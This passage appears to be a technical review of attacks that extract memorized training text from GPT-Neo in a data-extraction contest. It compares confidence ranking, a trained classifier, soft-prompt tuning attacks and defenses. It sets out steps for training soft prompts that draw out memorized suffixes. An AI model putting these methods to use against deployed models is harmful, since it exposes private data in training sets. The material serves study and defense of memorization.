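Top-guess accuracy varies by 2.2 points, but the contest score varies by 12.4. Ranking by calibrated confidence gave four fewer correct suffixes than ranking by perplexity, but it placed 58 more correct suffixes before the 100th error.

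At this level of accuracy, ranking guesses randomly would give a contest score of about 10%, and ranking them perfectly would give about 51%. Perplexity closes a little over half of that gap, and calibrated confidence closes about two-thirds. Calibration also raised the contest score by about six points when the attack used a soft prompt, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Calibrated confidence and comparison with a second model differ by only six guesses, which is too few to matter. Calibrated confidence is more practical because it needs only GPT-Neo. The experiments in *Ethicist* use models trained on the Pile, so the second model was probably one that the contest barred. Comparison with a second model also helped only when the prefix was long enough.

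Zlib probably scored low because its formula divides by perplexity and so orders guesses largely by how well they compress. Al Sahili and colleagues used the logarithm of perplexity instead and lost only 0.4 points of AUROC. Yu and colleagues describe a ratio that uses perplexity itself, but they lost less than one point of contest score. Their result doesn't fit this explanation unless their program used the logarithm.

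None of these papers compares calibrated confidence with S-ReCaLL on the same guesses. The two measures correct for predictable text in different ways, so an attacker might gain by combining them. For their contest entry, Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead trained a classifier to judge the guesses.

### Is the score a probability?

*Ethicist* presents calibrated confidence as a number that an attacker can interpret as the probability that a guess is correct. The values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each prefix, but the division guarantees that sum even if none of the candidates is correct.

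The chance that candidate *i* is correct is

$$\Pr(i\text{ correct})=\Pr(\text{true suffix sampled})\times\Pr(i\text{ correct}\mid\text{true suffix sampled}).$$

At best, calibrated confidence estimates the second factor. If the model produces the same wrong licence 100 times, that licence gets a confidence of 1. If an attacker samples only once, the single candidate also gets a confidence of 1. The problem is fairly common, because even with the soft prompt, the true suffix never appeared among 100 samples for about 31% of the prefixes.

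The score also tends to exaggerate differences between candidates. With plain sampling, a candidate's count is roughly proportional to its probability, so multiplying the count by the probability gives a score roughly proportional to the probability squared. Two candidates with probabilities in a ratio of 60 to 40 get confidences of 69% and 31%.

The averages in *Ethicist* show how large the resulting error is. Correct predictions had an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.67, and 63% of the predictions were correct. The average over all predictions was therefore

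$$0.63\times 0.95+0.37\times 0.67\approx 0.85.$$

If the score were a true probability, the attack would have been right about 85% of the time. Wrong guesses had an average confidence of 0.67, which as a probability would mean that about two in three guesses with that score were correct.

This matters little in the contest if the attacker makes one guess per prefix, because only the order of the guesses counts. It matters more if the attacker is considering second guesses, which are worth making only if their actual chance of being right is high enough. An attacker with training examples could check how often guesses at each confidence level are correct and adjust the confidence values to match.

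## The Delft entry and its trained classifier

Al-Kaswan and colleagues used GPT-Neo's loss to choose a guess for each prefix. They didn't rely on it to compare guesses for different prefixes, where it works badly, and trained a classifier for that instead. Their attack has four steps:

1. GPT-Neo generates 100 candidates for each prefix, using the contrastive search settings described earlier.
2. The attack keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and discards the other 99.
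3. A binary classifier estimates the probability that the remaining guess is correct.
4. The attack sorts the guesses for all prefixes by that probability, highest first.

For 1,000 prefixes, the team generates 100,000 candidates and submits 1,000 guesses. The attack took about an hour on an RTX 3080, which the team says is about as fast as the organizers' baseline. It uses only GPT-Neo's output and loss, and leaves the model unchanged.

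### Training examples and features

The team ran the first two steps on all 15,000 released training examples. At an hour per thousand prefixes, that would have taken around 15 hours, but the contest didn't limit preparation time. This gave them 15,000 guesses, which they could label as correct or wrong because the true suffixes were public. They trained the classifier on the first 14,000 and tested it on the last 1,000.

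About half of the guesses were correct, so the training data had many examples of both correct and incorrect guesses. If the team had kept all 100 candidates per prefix, the training set would have had 1.4 million examples, many of them nearly identical. The team reports that keeping only the lowest-loss candidate improved the attack and saved computation.

The classifier received four inputs for each candidate: the prefix text, the candidate text, the candidate's loss, and the number of distinct candidates GPT-Neo had produced for that prefix.

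A classifier needs numbers, so the team converted the texts in two ways. TF-IDF, a standard word-frequency method, gives each word in a text a weight. In its simplest form the weight is

$$\text{count of the word in the text}\times\log\frac{\text{number of texts}}{\text{number of texts containing the word}}.$$

If "the" occurs in 12,000 of 14,000 texts, each use gets a weight of 0.15, while a town's name that occurs in 14 texts gets 6.9. This weighting produced 28,182 numbers per example. The alternative was a neural network, all-mpnet-base-v2, that represents the meaning of a text as 768 numbers.

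The text can help because a low loss means different things for different kinds of text. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers the team tried, multiplies every feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total *z* into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The wrong disclaimer from the earlier example has a loss of 0.08, and the real address has a loss of 0.20. If the classifier has learned *z* = 3 − 10 × loss, it gives the disclaimer a probability of 90% and the address 73%, so the disclaimer still wrongly ranks first. If the disclaimer's words also lower *z* by 1.7 and the address's words raise it by 0.8, the probabilities become 62% and 86%, and the address ranks first.

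The team measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values among the examples and checking how much worse the classifier performed. Loss mattered most by a wide margin, followed by the candidate's text and then the prefix's text. The number of distinct candidates contributed very little.

That last result may understate the value of the count. When GPT-Neo strongly favors one continuation, the loss is low and there are few distinct candidates, so the loss still provides much of the same information after the count is shuffled. The classifier also wasn't given how often the chosen candidate came up, which is a more useful number. In *Ethicist*, that number was much higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

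### Fourteen classifiers

The team compared 14 combinations of features and classifiers on the 1,000 held-back examples. Precision here is the share of guesses marked as correct that really were correct.

| Text features | Classifier | Precision | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSklearn's own | AutoSklearn | 84.1% | 40.5% |
| Word frequencies | Logistic regression | 80.8% | 39.7% |
| Sentence vectors | AutoSklearn | 80.7% | 39.7% |
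| Word frequencies | Gradient boosting | 76.6% | 36.5% |
| Sentence vectors | Gradient boosting | 77.6% | 35.9% |
| Sentence vectors | Logistic regression | 78.0% | 34.5% |
| – | Organizers' baseline | – | 30.1% |

AutoSklearn is a program that tries many classifiers and settings and combines the best. It trained for ten minutes, and every model it selected used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Logistic regression on word frequencies trained in about three seconds and recovered eight fewer suffixes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

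The other eight combinations scored between 9.7% and 30.2%, so none clearly beat the baseline. They included support vector machines, naive Bayes and linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent. Two scored 9.7% and 12.6%, about what a random order would give. Some of these classifiers could not estimate probabilities, so the team removed the guesses those classifiers marked as wrong and sorted the rest by loss, which has the original problem of comparing losses across prefixes.

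AutoSklearn's score is 34% higher than the baseline's, but the two attacks use different candidates as well as different rankings. The paper doesn't give the score for the same 1,000 guesses sorted by loss alone, which would have isolated the classifier's effect. In *Ethicist*, where a similar share of guesses was correct, sorting by perplexity gave a score of 32.2%. If sorting the Delft guesses by loss would have given a similar score, the classifier accounts for most of the ten-point gain.

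That is a good result for such a lightweight addition, though *Ethicist* later reached 38.0% with calibrated confidence, which needs no labelled examples. The 2.5-point gap is small enough to be due to different test examples.

The need for labelled examples is a bigger drawback outside the contest. Al Sahili and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize correct guesses on this benchmark, using the scores from their membership inference methods as features. It reached an AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 87.3% for the best single method. They caution that a real attacker seldom has enough labelled extractions, both correct and wrong, to train such a classifier. The Delft team had 14,000 passages with known suffixes, chosen in the same way as the test passages. An attacker could collect labelled examples from public text that was probably in the training data, such as common licences,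 but a classifier trained on licences may be of little use for private letters.

### The validation score

The trained AutoSklearn classifier scored 41.3% on the organizers' validation set. The team had picked the best of 14 combinations on the internal test set, which tends to inflate the winner's score. The validation result is a useful check because those examples played no part in the choice.

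Al-Kaswan and colleagues also show how the classifier marked the 1,000 validation guesses:

| | Marked correct | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess was correct | 445 | 77 |
| Guess was wrong | 87 | 391 |

So 522 of the lowest-loss candidates were correct, and the classifier judged 83.6% of all guesses rightly.

These counts don't fit the reported score if counting stopped at the 100th error. Sorting the guesses by the classifier's probability should put the 532 it marked as correct first, and only 87 of those are wrong. The attack would therefore have recovered at least 445 suffixes before its 100th error, a contest score of at least 44.5%.

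The score would fit better if the team's "10% false positive rate" meant stopping after 46 to 48 errors, as either stricter reading of the phrase implies. But the team's score for the baseline suggests a limit of 100 errors. The team may have scored the baseline with the organizers' program and its own attack differently, or the table and the score may come from different runs. If the team did stop counting early, its entry was better than its published scores suggest. The stage-by-stage figures below treat the 40.5% as recall at 100 errors.

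### A different kind of membership inference

Al-Kaswan and colleagues call their classifier a membership inference attack, which they define in the usual way as distinguishing training text from other text. Membership inference tests on language models normally use human-written text for both groups.

The Delft classifier was trained to distinguish GPT-Neo's correct continuations, labeled "members", from its wrong ones, labeled "non-members". Every example consisted of a genuine prefix from the training data followed by 50 tokens that GPT-Neo had generated. No example contained human-written text from outside the training data.

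A wrong continuation may even come from the training data. If GPT-Neo continues one licence with a paragraph from another, that paragraph may occur many times in the Pile, but not after this prefix, so the classifier still has to reject it.

The same signal performs very differently on the two tasks. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the usual kind of membership inference on GPT-Neo 1.3B, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 unseen texts from each source in the Pile. Loss had an AUROC of 50.0% on web pages and 51.0% on Wikipedia, hardly better than guessing. On the 15,000 contest examples, Al Sahili and colleagues found that likelihood separated correct guesses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 83.3%.

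The main reason is probably the choice of passages. GPT-Neo was trained on most texts only about once, so an ordinary training text may have left almost no trace in the model. Duan and colleagues also found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles occurred in the training set. In the contest, by contrast, a correct guess is a passage that GPT-Neo has memorized well enough to reproduce word for word, while a wrong guess is at least partly made up.

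High scores in the usual kind of test can also be misleading. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined datasets in which the training texts were older than the unseen ones. They trained a classifier that counted words and had no access to any language model. On one widely used set of Wikipedia excerpts, it reached an AUROC of 99%, largely by looking for years such as 2023. Attacks that scored well on such data may have detected a text's date rather than memorization. When Meeus and colleagues tested a range of attacks on random splits of the Pile, using a larger model called Pythia, the attacks performed close to chance.

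Because the Delft classifier also takes the text as input, it could have relied on similar shortcuts. Al Sahili and colleagues tested how well wording alone predicts correctness on the contest data, and a classifier using only word counts reached 64.2%. So some kinds of text are more often correct than others, but the model's own probabilities are much more informative. The importance of loss in the Delft classifier also suggests this.

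Using such a shortcut is legitimate in the contest. If guesses about one kind of licence are usually right, an attacker should rank them near the top. But the entry's success is not evidence that anyone can tell whether GPT-Neo was trained on a given document. Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2024) define extraction and membership inference as separate games.

### Where the other suffixes were lost

The attack recovered 405 of the 1,000 suffixes in the internal test and missed 595. It lost them at three points:

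| Stage | Suffixes remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test prefixes | 1,000 | – |
| Correct suffix among the 100 candidates | 669 | 331 |
| Correct suffix has the lowest loss | 498 | 171 |
| Correct guess comes before the 100th error | 405 | 93 |

The attack generated the correct suffix for 66.9% of prefixes, which was the limit set by generation alone. Filtering reduced this to 49.8%. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite the 49.8% to support their belief that they were "approaching the limit set by the generation step", but that figure includes the filter's losses. The attack scored points for only 61% of the correct suffixes it had generated.

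They are right that generation was the largest source of loss, with 56% of the missing suffixes. The filter accounts for another 29% and the final ordering for 16%. A rough calculation shows what fixing each stage would be worth if the later stages kept their current success rates:

- If GPT-Neo had generated every correct suffix, the attack would have gained about 200.
- If the attack had always chosen the correct suffix when it was available, it would have gained about 139.
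- If the final order had been perfect, it would have gained 93.

The estimate for generation is optimistic, because a suffix that never appears in 100 attempts probably has a high loss and would often fail at the next stage too.

Nobody has found a good way to recover the 171 suffixes that the attack generated but the filter discarded. The eleven criteria that Al Sahili and colleagues compared were practically no better than likelihood at choosing among candidates for the same prefix. The Delft classifier wasn't trained to make this choice, because its training data had only one candidate per prefix.

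The team submitted one guess per prefix, and second guesses would probably not have helped much. The lowest-loss candidate was wrong for 502 of the 1,000 prefixes, and the correct suffix was among the other candidates for only 171 of those (34%). An attacker can't tell which first guesses are wrong, and across all 1,000 prefixes, second guesses would be right at most 17% of the time, which assumes the correct suffix was always the next candidate by loss. A few second guesses might still have been worth submitting.

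That leaves generation as the most promising place for improvement. Al-Kaswan and colleagues reached the same conclusion, though their argument for it was flawed. They had varied only the decoding method and always given GPT-Neo the prefix unchanged. They suggested changing the model's input instead, by rewording the prompt or training an addition to the prefix.

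## Soft prompts trained to draw out memorized text

Two papers published in 2023 describe attacks that put a soft prompt in front of every prefix. A soft prompt is a set of vectors, trained in this case to make GPT-Neo more likely to continue with the memorized suffix. The Delft team had suggested training an addition to the prefix, among other changes. The stronger attack reached a contest score of 53.8%, compared with 40.5% for the Delft entry. Neither attack, nor any of its successors, is a documented contest entry.

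### How prompt tuning works

A language model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. In GPT-Neo 1.3B an embedding has 2,048 numbers, so a 50-token prefix enters the model as 50 such vectors. An ordinary prompt can only use the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) removed this restriction. Their method places vectors that can take any values before the input and trains them while the model's weights stay fixed. They wanted to adapt one model to many tasks without storing a separate copy for each.

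To use the method for extraction, an attacker

1. chooses a number of vectors, often 100, and gives them starting values, such as the embeddings of random words;
2. takes a passage with a known suffix and feeds the model the soft prompt, the prefix and the suffix, in that order;
3. computes the loss of the suffix from the probabilities that the model gives its tokens;
4. uses backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, to find how the loss would change with each number in the soft prompt (these rates of change are the gradient);
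5. moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss;
6. repeats steps 2 to 5 for thousands of passages, usually going through the whole set many times.

The attacker then puts the same trained soft prompt before every new prefix and generates candidates as usual. A prompt of 100 vectors contains 204,800 numbers, or about one for every 6,300 parameters in GPT-Neo 1.3B.

### What the attacker needs

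Prompt tuning requires more access to the model than a decoding attack, which needs only the model's output. The attacker must compute gradients, which normally requires the weights, and feed vectors directly into the model, which a text-only service does not allow. Contestants could do both because anyone can download GPT-Neo.

The attacker also needs passages from the training data with known suffixes. The organizers released 15,000, which entrants could use however they liked to develop an attack, according to Google Research's contest page. *Ethicist* argues that a real attacker could get such examples too, because large training sets usually include public text such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

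That is plausible if the attacker, like the organizers, keeps only passages that the model can complete from a longer context. But as with the Delft classifier, training on public text may not help much with private text, and neither 2023 paper tests this.

### A 9-point gain with greedy decoding

The simpler attack comes from *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, by Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues, most of them at Amazon. They trained the soft prompt on 14,000 examples and compared two objectives, the loss over the whole passage and the loss over the suffix alone. Both improved extraction, but the suffix loss worked better. The attacker already has the prefix, so training the prompt to predict it does not help.

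A 100-vector soft prompt with greedy decoding raised top-guess accuracy from 45.0% to 54.3%. Longer prompts added little. A 150-vector prompt with a beam search of width 20 raised accuracy to 61.4%, the highest figure in the paper.

The prompt helped more with long suffixes than with short ones, because small improvements at each position add up. It added 5.3 points for five-token suffixes and 9.3 for the full 50 tokens.

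Ozdayi and colleagues don't order their guesses across prefixes, so their attack has no contest score.

### Extra weight on the hardest tokens

Zhang, Wen and Huang of Tsinghua University, who wrote *Ethicist*, start from the same suffix loss. For a soft prompt *X*, a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*, it is

$$L_{\text{standard}}=-\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\log \Pr(s_i\mid X,p,s_{<i}).$$

They add a second loss that covers only the *N* suffix tokens to which the model currently gives the lowest probability:

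$$L_{\text{hard}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in H}\log \Pr(s_i\mid X,p,s_{<i}),$$

where *H* is the set of those tokens. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{standard}}+\alpha L_{\text{hard}}.$$

They call the second term a smoothing loss because it evens out the losses across the suffix. They use 100 vectors, *N* = 5 and α = 0.7. Each of the five hardest tokens then has a weight of 1/50 + 0.7/5 = 0.16, compared with 0.02 for each of the other 45, so it counts eight times as much.

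The extra term helps because nucleus sampling cuts off unlikely tokens. For example, at the last position of a four-token suffix, a wrong token might have a probability of 0.75 and the correct one 0.20. With the threshold of 0.7 used in *Ethicist*, and ignoring temperature, the wrong token reaches the threshold by itself, so the attack always picks it. The table compares two ways a soft prompt could improve this suffix.

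| | Probabilities of the correct tokens | Product | Chance with nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Easy tokens improved | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Hard token improved | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.20 | 42% |

Both improvements roughly double the probability of the whole suffix and lower the standard loss by about the same amount, but only the second lets the attack generate the suffix. If the wrong token's probability drops to 0.55, that token no longer fills the nucleus by itself, and the attack picks the correct token with a probability of 0.40/0.95, or 42%. With plain sampling, the two improvements would be almost equally good.

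The standard loss already emphasizes unlikely tokens to some extent. The size of its gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so the gradient is 16 times as large for a token at 0.20 as for one at 0.95. The smoothing loss strengthens this emphasis, so it probably wouldn't change the results dramatically.

### Which part of the attack helps most?

*Ethicist* tests the method with and without each part, using 1,000 prefixes and 100 samples per prefix. The soft prompt figures are averages over three random seeds.

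| Soft prompt | Smoothing loss | Ranking | Top-guess accuracy | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | perplexity | 51.3% | 32.2% |
| no | – | calibrated confidence | 50.9% | 38.0% |
| yes | no | perplexity | 60.8% | 44.6% |
| yes | no | comparison with a second model | 62.4% | 48.7% |
| yes | no | calibrated confidence | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| yes | yes | perplexity | 62.3% | 47.5% |
| yes | yes | calibrated confidence | 62.8% | 53.8% |

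Most of the gain comes from ordinary prompt tuning. With guesses ranked by perplexity, it raises accuracy by 9.5 points and the contest score by 12.4. The score rises more partly because a list with fewer wrong guesses runs longer before its 100th error.

In the full attack, calibrated confidence adds 6.3 points to the contest score but only half a point to accuracy. The smoothing loss adds 1.6 points to accuracy and 1.4 to the contest score. Results varied by about half a point between seeds, so the smoothing loss probably does help, but only by about 15 suffixes in a thousand.

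The soft prompt seems to help more with suffixes that GPT-Neo could already produce than with those it never produces. With the prompt, the 100 samples contained the correct suffix for 69% of prefixes, while Al-Kaswan and colleagues reached 66.9% without one. The comparison is rough, because their candidates were probably more random, which helps to find rare continuations. But it suggests that the prompt mainly makes occasional suffixes more frequent, which makes them easier for an attacker to recognize.

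### Beam search found more suffixes but scored lower

*Ethicist* also compares four decoding methods with the same kind of soft prompt.

| Decoding | Top-guess accuracy | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 58.7% | 47.1% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 64.5% | 47.9% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 62.7% | 50.8% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.7 | 62.8% | 53.8% |

Beam search recovered the most suffixes, but its contest score of 47.9% was almost six points below that of nucleus sampling. Beam search produces no counts for calibrated confidence to use. Nucleus sampling scored nearly the same, 47.5%, when its guesses were ranked by perplexity. Beam search's low score therefore seems to come from the order of its guesses rather than the guesses themselves.

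An attacker might combine the advantages of both methods by taking guesses from beam search and estimating confidence in them from a separate run of random samples. *Ethicist* doesn't test this combination.

### A different prompt for each prefix

A fixed soft prompt uses the same values for every passage in the benchmark, but values that help with a software licence may not help with an address list. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, trained a second neural network, the generator, to produce a new soft prompt for each prefix. The generator takes the prefix and outputs 50 vectors, which go before the prefix in GPT-Neo's input. Training adjusts only the generator.

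When the researchers initialized the generator at random, the attack recovered no suffixes, apparently because the vectors were too different from GPT-Neo's normal inputs. They instead copied GPT-Neo's embeddings into the generator and set certain matrices to zero, so that each layer at first passed its input through unchanged. The generator therefore began by outputting the prefix's embeddings.

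These are the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Added before the prefix | Top-guess accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.0% |
| The first 50 tokens in the vocabulary | 39.2% |
| A copy of the prefix | 10.0% |
| One trained soft prompt for all prefixes | 53.2% |
| A generated soft prompt for each prefix | 65.1% |

Using a copy of the prefix as the prompt makes extraction much worse, probably because GPT-Neo then continues the repetition. The generator starts from that prompt and still ends up almost 12 points ahead of the fixed prompt.

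The generator is much larger than a fixed soft prompt, and its size alone could explain the gain. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the generator the same input for every prefix. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 63.0%, close to the 64.1% of an ordinary soft prompt. So the advantage depends on the generator's access to the prefix. Wang and colleagues report no contest scores, and nobody seems to have combined their generator with calibrated confidence.

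### CoSPED and the limits of better losses

The latest of these attacks on the benchmark is by Yang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *CoSPED*. It returns to a single soft prompt and tries several additions to the loss:

- The focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well.
- The dynamic loss works like the smoothing loss in *Ethicist* but covers more than five tokens when the overall loss is high. At an overall loss of 0.5, for example, it covers seven.
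- The additive loss gives extra weight to tokens that the model often got wrong during training.
- The common loss gives extra weight to the most frequent tenth of the vocabulary.

The standard loss alone gave 61.2% accuracy, and the best combination gave 64.9%. The final attack recovered 65.2% of suffixes. Yang and colleagues compare this with 62.3% for *Ethicist* and 54.3% for the attack by Ozdayi and colleagues.

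The lead over *Ethicist* is smaller than it looks. The 62.3% matches the result for *Ethicist* without calibrated confidence, and *Ethicist* with beam search had already reached 64.5%. Yang and colleagues also got 64.5% from beam search using only the standard loss. Their additions together therefore improve on a simpler attack by less than one percentage point, or about seven suffixes in a thousand.

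They also introduce an odd decoding method called self-consistency. From each group of three candidates, it keeps the one whose share of distinct tokens is closest to 70%, so a 50-token candidate with 35 distinct tokens would be ideal. The choice doesn't depend on whether the candidates agree or on the probability the model assigns them. The method still reached 64.2%, perhaps because the candidates in a group were usually the same.

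CoSPED reports no contest score either. Accuracy has stayed close to 65% since *Ethicist*, and its successors aren't designed to improve the ordering of guesses, where the 2023 results suggest there is more to gain.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reuse a prompt trained on GPT-Neo 1.3B with the 2.7B model. Because the larger model's embeddings are longer, they replaced each prompt vector with the closest vocabulary token, which gave them the first 100 tokens in the vocabulary. The larger model's accuracy fell from 59.0% to 38.4%. The vectors had probably started as the embeddings of those tokens and moved little during training. Lester and colleagues also found that the tokens closest to a trained prompt were often the ones it had started from. If so, the useful part of the prompt must lie in the small shifts away from real tokens, which rounding removes.

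Soft prompts trained for other purposes may transfer better between models. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that ProPILE, which uses soft prompts to extract personal details, transferred its prompts from one model to another. Yang and colleagues suggest that prompts transfer more easily when they target short personal details than when they target 50 consecutive tokens.

### The same technique as a defense

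A soft prompt can also make extraction harder. Ozdayi and colleagues propose that the owner of a model behind an API train a prompt and add it to every query. The owner chooses a target loss, θ, then adjusts the prompt to raise the loss on known passages when it is below θ and to lower it as usual when it is above. Training stops when the average loss reaches θ. A prompt of one vector was enough, and training took about a minute on eight GPUs.

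The table shows how much greedy decoding recovered and how well the model predicted unseen text from the Pile. GPT-2 is again the control.

| Model | θ | Suffixes recovered | Perplexity on unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | no defense | 45.0% | 9.21 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.5 | 10.8% | 9.76 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.75 | 2.2% | 10.27 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1 | 1.0% | 10.78 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | – | 1.9% | 17.16 |

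At θ = 1, extraction fell by 97.7% and perplexity rose by 16.9%. The protected GPT-Neo reproduced less of the benchmark than GPT-2 did and had much lower perplexity. The perplexity comparison is biased toward GPT-Neo, though, because GPT-2 had never been trained on this kind of dataset.

These figures come only from greedy decoding with 50-token prefixes. Ozdayi and colleagues didn't test the defense against their soft-prompt attack, because a user of the API would have no access to gradients. That is reasonable, but such a user could still send a longer prefix or sample many times. The defense also fixes only the average loss, so the loss on some passages can stay far below the average. At θ = 0.5, a suffix with average loss would have a probability of about 1 in 70 billion, yet greedy decoding still recovered more than a tenth of the suffixes. If the model's weights are public, an attacker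 can also leave out the protective prompt.

Yang and colleagues instead changed the model's weights. They adapted ROME, a method for editing individual facts in a model, to make GPT-Neo less likely to produce the first token of each memorized suffix. CoSPED's accuracy fell from 63.9% to zero, and the share of prefixes for which the first five tokens were correct fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. GPT-Neo's accuracy at predicting the last word of unrelated passages also fell slightly, from 27.7% to 26.0%.

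Complete suffixes may be easier to recover than that zero implies. The edit targets only the first token, so an attacker could try several likely first tokens and let the model continue from each. Yang and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Does the prompt reveal memorized text or teach it?

Some of the gain from soft prompts could come from learning what the passages are like, because the training and test passages are similar. If the training examples include 20 excerpts from the same licence, the prompt might make that licence's wording more likely after any similar prefix, even in a model that had never memorized it. Papers on soft prompts usually attribute the whole gain to memorized text that simpler attacks had missed.

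This doesn't affect the contest score, but it matters to anyone using the results to estimate how much GPT-Neo has memorized.

Text the soft prompt learned from its training examples can't explain every success. If the attack recovers a street address that appears nowhere in those examples, the address must have come from GPT-Neo's weights. The source is in doubt mainly for stock phrases, which the prompt could have learned from the examples.

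Ozdayi and colleagues found no sign of overfitting, because the loss on test passages didn't rise during training. This rules out a prompt that fits only its training examples, but the prompt could still have learned their general style, which would also lower the loss on test passages because they share that style.

A negative control could settle whether the extracted text was memorized. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes the best version, which is to run the same procedure on text that the model cannot have seen. Anything the procedure appears to extract there is a false positive. A weaker version uses the same text but a model that wasn't trained on it.

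*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the study Cooper was criticizing, fine-tuned large commercial and open models on some books and then tried to extract others. As a control, it also fine-tuned models on synthetic stories. Cooper objects that this changes the fine-tuning data but not whether the model had already seen the tested book. Fine-tuning on real novels might also make a model better at writing like a novelist, which would produce more chance matches. The study counted matches as short as five words, so chance is a much bigger problem there than with 50 exact tokens. But the same uncertainty about style applies to soft prompts.

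Zhou, Xiang and colleagues ran the weaker control on a related task in *Quantifying and Analyzing Entity-level Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023). They split the Enron emails in the Pile into sender, recipient, date and content, then gave a model some of these details and had it supply a missing one. They used prefix tuning, a relative of prompt tuning that adds trained vectors at every layer of the model.

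The best type of prompt recovered about 9% of the missing details from models trained on the Pile. Prompts trained in the same way for OPT and Llama, two Meta models similar in size to the largest Pile model tested, recovered no more than 0.4%. OPT's training data left out the Enron emails, and Meta doesn't mention them in describing Llama's. So in this experiment, very little of the success on the Pile models came from what the prompts had learned.

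Zhou and colleagues also trained prompts on false examples, with the details shuffled so that no combination matched a real email. The prompts couldn't have picked up the right answers from these examples, but the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J still recovered up to 5.7% of the true details when given the prompts.

This is good evidence that soft prompts can reveal memorized text, but it doesn't apply directly to the contest. The next line of a licence may be easier to guess from style than a name in an email. Zhou and colleagues also suspected that long prompts and very large training sets make a prompt more likely to learn answers from its training examples. Their best results came from prompts of 5 to 10 vectors, and their tests with false examples used at most 1,000 examples. The contest attacks typically used 100 vectors and more than 12,000 examples.

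An equivalent control for the contest would take little compute. Researchers could train a soft prompt for GPT-2, which recovers 1.9% of the suffixes without one, on the same 14,000 examples and measure the change. If the rate stayed near 2%, almost all of the nine-point gain on GPT-Neo would be memorized text. If it rose to 8%, much of the gain might come from the prompt's training rather than from text GPT-Neo had memorized, although GPT-2 has probably memorized some common licences itself. None of the papers on this benchmark reports such a test.

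When a single fixed prompt draws out a passage, memorization by GPT-Neo is probably the main explanation, because the prompt is small and the same for every passage, and an exact match of 50 tokens is hard to produce otherwise. The case for memorization is weaker when a generator produces the prompt. One transformer layer as wide as GPT-Neo 1.3B's has about 50 million parameters, hundreds of times as many as a fixed prompt, and the generator also takes the prefix as input. It could learn to recognize a particular licence and produce prompts that encode some of its wording.

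Wang and colleagues' largest relative gain was on the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, where accuracy rose from 18.9% to 42.1%. This is an increase of 123%, though their abstract gives it as 112.75%. The small model may have memorized far more than earlier attacks could extract, as they conclude, or the generator may have supplied part of the text. Their test with a constant input can't distinguish between these explanations, because a generator that had learned the licences would also need the prefix to select the right one.

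## What the attacks recovered and what held them back

The best attack with a published contest score recovered 53.8% of the suffixes before its 100th error. GPT-Neo never produced most of the others in 100 attempts, although it can produce nearly all of them when given more of the text before the prefix.

### Results per 1,000 prefixes

The table shows the main results on one scale. The last column is the share of correct top guesses that came before the 100th error. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

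| Attack | Suffix among the candidates | Top guess correct | Correct before the 100th error | Share of correct guesses that scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline sampling (Yu and colleagues) | – | 370 | 325 | 88% |
| Beam search, width 2 (Yu and colleagues) | – | 506 | 320 | 63% |
| Averaging over context lengths (Yu and colleagues) | – | 474 | 346 | 73% |
| Nucleus sampling, ranked by perplexity (*Ethicist*) | – | 513 | 322 | 63% |
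| Nucleus sampling, ranked by calibrated confidence (*Ethicist*) | – | 509 | 380 | 75% |
| Contest entry with classifier (Al-Kaswan and colleagues) | 669 | 498 | 405 | 81% |
| Soft prompt with beam search (*Ethicist*) | – | 645 | 479 | 74% |
| Soft prompt with calibrated confidence (*Ethicist*) | about 690 | 628 | 538 | 86% |

The papers used different test passages, so a gap of three or four points between two papers' results may be chance. The attacks in the first five rows had no training stage, but the Delft classifier learned from 14,000 labelled guesses and the soft prompts from 12,600 passages. The Delft attack took about an hour on a consumer graphics card, while each experiment in *Ethicist* took up to 20 hours on a V100, a data-center card newer than the contest's P100.

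Overall accuracy is more certain than the differences. When Al Sahili and colleagues ran tuned sampling without a soft prompt on all 15,000 training examples, the most likely candidate was correct for 49.0% of them, with a standard error of 0.4 points.

The lead of the full *Ethicist* attack over the Delft entry is 133 suffixes, far too many to be chance. Comparing where the two attacks lost suffixes shows where most of the lead came from:

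| Reason for the loss | Delft entry | Full *Ethicist* attack |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix never appeared among 100 candidates | 331 | about 310 |
| Attack chose another candidate | 171 | about 62 |
| Correct guess came after the 100th error | 93 | 90 |

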